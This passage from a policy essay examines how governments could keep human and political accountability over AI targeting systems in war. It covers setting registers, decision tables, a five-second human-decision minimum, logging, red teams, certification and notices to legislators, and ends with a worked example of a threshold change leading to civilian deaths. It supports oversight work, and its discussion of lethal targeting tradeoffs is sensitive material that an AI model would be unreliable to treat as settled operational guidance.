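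Together, these ideas amount to a register of settings. Each entry would give the setting's value, its owner, the reason for the value, its effect in tests and its expiry date. Commanders would own most settings, and a minister would own the few that change how much civilian harm or risk of a wider war the government accepts. The software would block any change that lacked the owner's signature.

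Signing could easily become routine. General Austin's standing answer to Colonel Gersten was to do as he saw best, which shows how a required approval can lose its meaning. A minister who reads that a confidence score will fall from 85 to 80 has little basis for questioning the change, so the form should state its effects, such as finding 100 more fighters and wrongly flagging 1,485 more people. Expiry dates also help if the list is short enough for a minister to read each time.

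The register could also encourage the micromanagement it was meant to prevent. A minister who adjusts a threshold every morning can redirect hundreds of strikes, whereas President Johnson could approve or reject only one bridge at a time. One safeguard is for the minister to approve a range and let the commander choose within it. Any intervention by the minister would be recorded in the same register, with reasons. This arrangement would slow decisions and require staff to test each change before anyone signs it.

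### Writing down who decides what

An essay in War on the Rocks urges allied governments to agree now, before they fully integrate these systems, on which judgements should stay human. The same exercise could settle which humans. A written table would work against both upward and downward merging, because it would tell ministers what to leave alone and officers what to refer. It might look like this:

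| Decision | Who decides | When it goes higher |
|---|---|---|
| A new category of target; the limit on expected civilian deaths | Minister | When it would widen the war |
| Order of attack; confidence score within the approved range | Theatre commander | When the commander wants to leave the range |
| One strike within the limits | Named officer | When an adviser sees a political risk that the limits miss |
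| Intercepting a missile | Duty officer or automatic system, by advance delegation | Beforehand, when the minister renews the conditions |

The third row is the hardest to write. The War on the Rocks essay describes a hypothetical enemy commander in a compound beside a site of great cultural importance. He is responsible for scores of allied deaths and is about to leave for an unknown destination. A strike would be lawful, but he is also in secret ceasefire talks. A rule based only on expected deaths would let an officer approve the strike alone. British targeting doctrine partly addresses this by providing a legal adviser to say whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser to say whether they should. The policy adviser can send the case to a minister, but only if somebody has told the adviser about the talks.

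A clear table can speed up decisions, because an officer who knows that a decision is hers doesn't lose time wondering whether to call headquarters. This matters because the usual objection to referring decisions upwards is that it is slow. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, recommends changing how armed forces delegate authority so that they can act quickly and at scale. If the American order for the boat campaign had covered survivors, Admiral Bradley would have known whether he had to ring the defence secretary.

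Principles alone do not give officers this certainty. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, criticises Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 for setting out principles but no operational standard. The Cove gives the example of a commander who has 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from a system that the commander neither built nor reviewed. An ally's standard would not be enough, because an Australian officer answers to Australian law.

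### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. This would address downward merging by making human approval the default and requiring a military to justify any exception. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, provided Congress was notified. Time-critical defences, such as those against incoming missiles, would be exempt.

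ARI takes the five-second figure from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. In less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a basic picture, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Locating other cars is simpler than deciding whether a lorry is military, so five seconds may be too few for a military operator. ARI's own account of the Patriot accidents in Iraq also suggests this, because it argues that crews with ten seconds or less could not meaningfully override the system.

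The second of those accidents also shows that a time limit can't help an officer who doesn't know the system is about to fire. After the first accident, the Army had told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate step. The officer in charge then ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. Five more seconds would have helped him only if the system had used them to warn him. ARI accepts that time is useless without training and a well-designed display.

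The delay would matter little in most attacks, but it would matter more where the enemy jams communications, because a drone that loses contact with its operator must either act on its own or abort its mission. ARI calls this the strongest case for autonomy. On a front where jamming is constant, commanders would need the waiver every day, and the exception could become normal practice.

The minimum would hardly affect decision support. An officer who spends five seconds on each target can approve 720 an hour, and the average on the first day of the Iran war was already about 86 seconds per target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways set no number but would require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If that meant ten minutes at each of four stages, 1,000 targets a day would occupy about 67 people on ten-hour shifts. An army could staff this,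 since the American cell of 2003 had more than 2,000 people, but the reviews would delay each strike by at least 40 minutes.

### A trace and an answer

Filler argues that software can make a decision easier to trace, though critics often say that AI makes it impossible to find out who was responsible for a strike. People under stress have always made decisions that outsiders can't reconstruct, because fear, haste and poor memory shape both the decision and the later account of it. An AI-enabled system can record the information it used and the options it rejected, while many human staffs leave no comparable record.

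He then distinguishes traceability, which is forensic evidence of how a system reached its output, from accountability, which means that a person must answer for the consequences. His example is a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy removes her from command even though no log records her touching the wheel, because she was responsible for having a crew that could sail safely without her.

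Filler argues persuasively that software can improve the evidence, though only if someone has designed the system to keep it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs and readable records of a model's reasoning that reflect how the model actually reached its output. But Annett and Giordano (2025) object in *The Agentic Database and Military Command* that showing which data an algorithm weighted most heavily doesn't explain why anyone should have acted on its output. Even a faithful log might show that a house ranked highly because of phone traffic, but it would not show why destroying the house was worth six lives.

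A useful record therefore has to include the person's reasoning as well as the machine's output. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* summarises Eli Talbert's suggestions for creating such a record. The system would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgement, and the analyst would write a one-sentence reason. A different person would authorise the attack. Investigators could then see whether the score had changed the analyst's mind, much as researchers could in the aircraft experiments. These steps would take a little more time per case, and after a few hundred cases analysts would probably be repeating the same reasons.

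Logs can also shift blame to people lower in the hierarchy, because they record every click by a captain but nothing of the meeting at which a minister demanded more targets. Filler calls the resulting evasion "moral car washing", in which senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control, and those at the bottom are held accountable. He divides responsibility among developers, operators, commanders and states, but does not include the minister as an individual. To capture the minister's part, the record would have to cover deadlines, staffing cuts and changes of setting as well as approvals. At Minab, a log of approvals alone would identify the officer who accepted the school as a target but omit the decision to keep civilian-harm specialists out of the planning.

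Filler recommends tamper-resistant logging. Who holds the logs would also matter, because a command that controls its own records can delay releasing them. An inspector outside the chain of command could keep a copy. But a second copy gives an enemy another place to steal the logs from, and some officers will write more cautiously if they expect an inspector to read their reasons.

### A team that challenges the shared assessment

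When a minister and an admiral read the same AI assessment, the minister may learn nothing new from the admiral's agreement. This can happen alongside upward merging, but also when both sides keep to their proper roles. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a case with obvious political stakes, in which an AI system that combined signals intelligence with public data led American analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship.

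The War on the Rocks essay proposes also using AI to challenge recommendations, as a "live red team" that tests each one against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The red team could point out that a similar strike had gone wrong, or that an ally would object. The essay admits that questioning a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saved. A red team built on the same model and data is also likely to repeat the first system's mistakes. It would need other sources and some human members, and it should report to the minister as well as the commander, who might otherwise filter its warnings.

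A small team could not examine every target, but it could check a random sample. Suppose it thoroughly investigates 50 of a day's 1,000 recommendations, chosen at random. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and the team can recognise the errors, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one that day, and after a week it would have a fair estimate of the error rate. It would still miss most of the individual mistakes, so it could support the officers who approve strikes but not replace them. Commanders may also learn to ignore a team that objects to everything.

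### What to demand from suppliers and users

Suppliers make some policy choices when they select training data and design a system, before any commander sees it. ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A "model card", a standard description of the system, would list its training data, known failures and the conditions in which forces should not use it. ARI cites the example of Maven, whose image recognition was trained on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It did badly when Americans tried to follow refugees in Ukraine, until its developers added satellite images of that country.

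Such a requirement could be added to current purchasing rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a hypothetical purchase of a targeting AI under the Pentagon's rules for buying software. The programme manager would be subject to the department's policy on responsible AI, but the software rules require no document specifically on human oversight. They also include no fixed check, before the programme enters its execution phase, that a person can exercise that oversight.

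A certificate describes a system only as it was when tested. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) therefore propose in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that armed forces monitor, retest and reapprove systems after fielding them. They would also halt development of any system that cannot be made to comply with international law. These checks would slow updates, and small suppliers might struggle to pay for them. A certificate can also lead users to trust a system too much, as the West Point cadets did with an adviser described as well tested.

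Training is meant to correct that. By Filler's standard, a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Few ministers could meet that standard, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to, but they could learn to ask how a threshold affects civilians and who benefits from changing it. The Government Accountability Office's two recommendations in October were more modest. It told the Pentagon to define the duties and meeting schedule of the office that oversees AI rules and to deal with its staff shortage, according to KJZZ, a public radio station in Arizona.

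### Confidential reports to legislators

A ministry could carry out all these measures without telling anyone outside it. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a designated legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. In the notice, the government would confirm that officials had established who deployed and commanded the weapon and had assessed proportionality. It would also state the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, but leave out the secret evidence. The committee would then publish a redacted finding.

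A ministry could fill in such a notice without having reviewed anything. Malik and colleagues propose letting the committee question the technical reviewers in closed session. They reason that a false summary is easy to write but hard for several people to sustain under follow-up questions, though they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight. Legislators may also lack the will to inspect routinely, which takes effort and wins few votes, but a dated notice at least gives them something specific to ask about.

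Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The statutes that give these committees access to secrets often deny them information about particular ongoing operations. The 72-hour limit also does not guarantee them a say beforehand, since a cyber weapon can take effect within minutes of authorisation.

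For decision support, it would be better to notify the committee when one of the minister's settings changes than to notify it of every strike, which would produce more notices than it could review. Reporting changes to settings would address the merging of political choices into software. It would also discourage officers from making such choices themselves, because they would later have to describe them to politicians.

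Other proposals concern what happens after a disaster. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes that civilian overseers be told that an incident occurred, who was accountable and what the military corrected, while technical details stay classified. Article 36, a British campaign group, wants states to be open about the AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, asks for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. He writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so pausing the whole system in the middle of a war could endanger the troops who rely on it. An enemy might also stage an incident to trigger a pause. Suspending only the setting or target category involved would carry less risk.

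### Measures already tried

Armed forces have used parts of several of these proposals, though seldom for software.

| Measure | Closest precedent | What remains on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Political sign-off | American approval of the casualty limit, until 2018 | A register covering scores and model changes |
| Table of decisions | American criteria for sensitive targets | A version that includes software settings |
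| Minimum time | None in American law | ARI's five seconds |
| Records | Maven's stored orders and damage assessments | A full record of what users saw and did, held outside the command |
| Challenge team | British policy advisers; rival intelligence agencies | An AI red team that also reports to the minister |
| Purchasing and training | The Pentagon's 2021 tenets, unevenly applied | Certification before contract award |
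| Reports to legislators | American notices of covert action | The 72-hour notice; Hudson's pause |

These precedents show that governments can run such procedures during a war, but not that the procedures work well. Malik and colleagues cite research on persistent weaknesses in how Congress oversees intelligence.

### One change of setting

Suppose an enemy fires rockets at a town from the backs of lorries. Software scores each lorry and flags those at 90 or above as probable launchers. On a typical day it finds 30 launchers and wrongly flags 6 ordinary lorries. The general in charge wants to lower the threshold to 80, which in tests finds 40 launchers and wrongly flags 24 ordinary lorries. The minister has approved thresholds from 85 to 95, so the general can't make the change alone.

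At nine in the morning the general's staff enter the request in the register, with the test results. The challenge team runs the model on its own recent pictures and finds that at the requested setting it would wrongly flag 36 lorries a day, because the harvest has begun and grain lorries with raised beds look like launchers. The change would find 10 more launchers and wrongly flag 30 more lorries, three for each extra launcher. At five in the afternoon the minister approves a score of 80 for seven days, on condition that a second source confirms each target. She signs and gives as her reason that rockets are killing people in the town every night. The engineers can now change the setting, and a legislative committee receives a confidential notice within 72 hours. The old setting stayed in use during the eight-hour review, and someone in the town may have died because of the delay.

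On the fourth day a strike kills a farmer and his two children in a grain lorry. The log shows that a captain judged the lorry to be a launcher before she saw its score, spent four minutes on the case and approved the strike without the second source that the condition required. On that evidence she has to answer for ignoring the condition. But the log also contains her request for a drone to take another look, and a colonel's reply that none was free and she should go ahead. The colonel has to explain that order. The general has to explain why he accepted a condition that his forces did not have enough drones to meet, unless he had warned the minister in writing, in which case the minister has to answer that question.

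The minister also has to defend the setting before the committee. She knew it would show officers under pressure about 36 ordinary lorries a day, and she judged the extra launchers worth the risk. The committee may agree with her. Without the register, the only name on file might have been the captain's, next to a number that an engineer had changed one evening. Even with the register, a committee controlled by her own party could read the notice and decline to call her.
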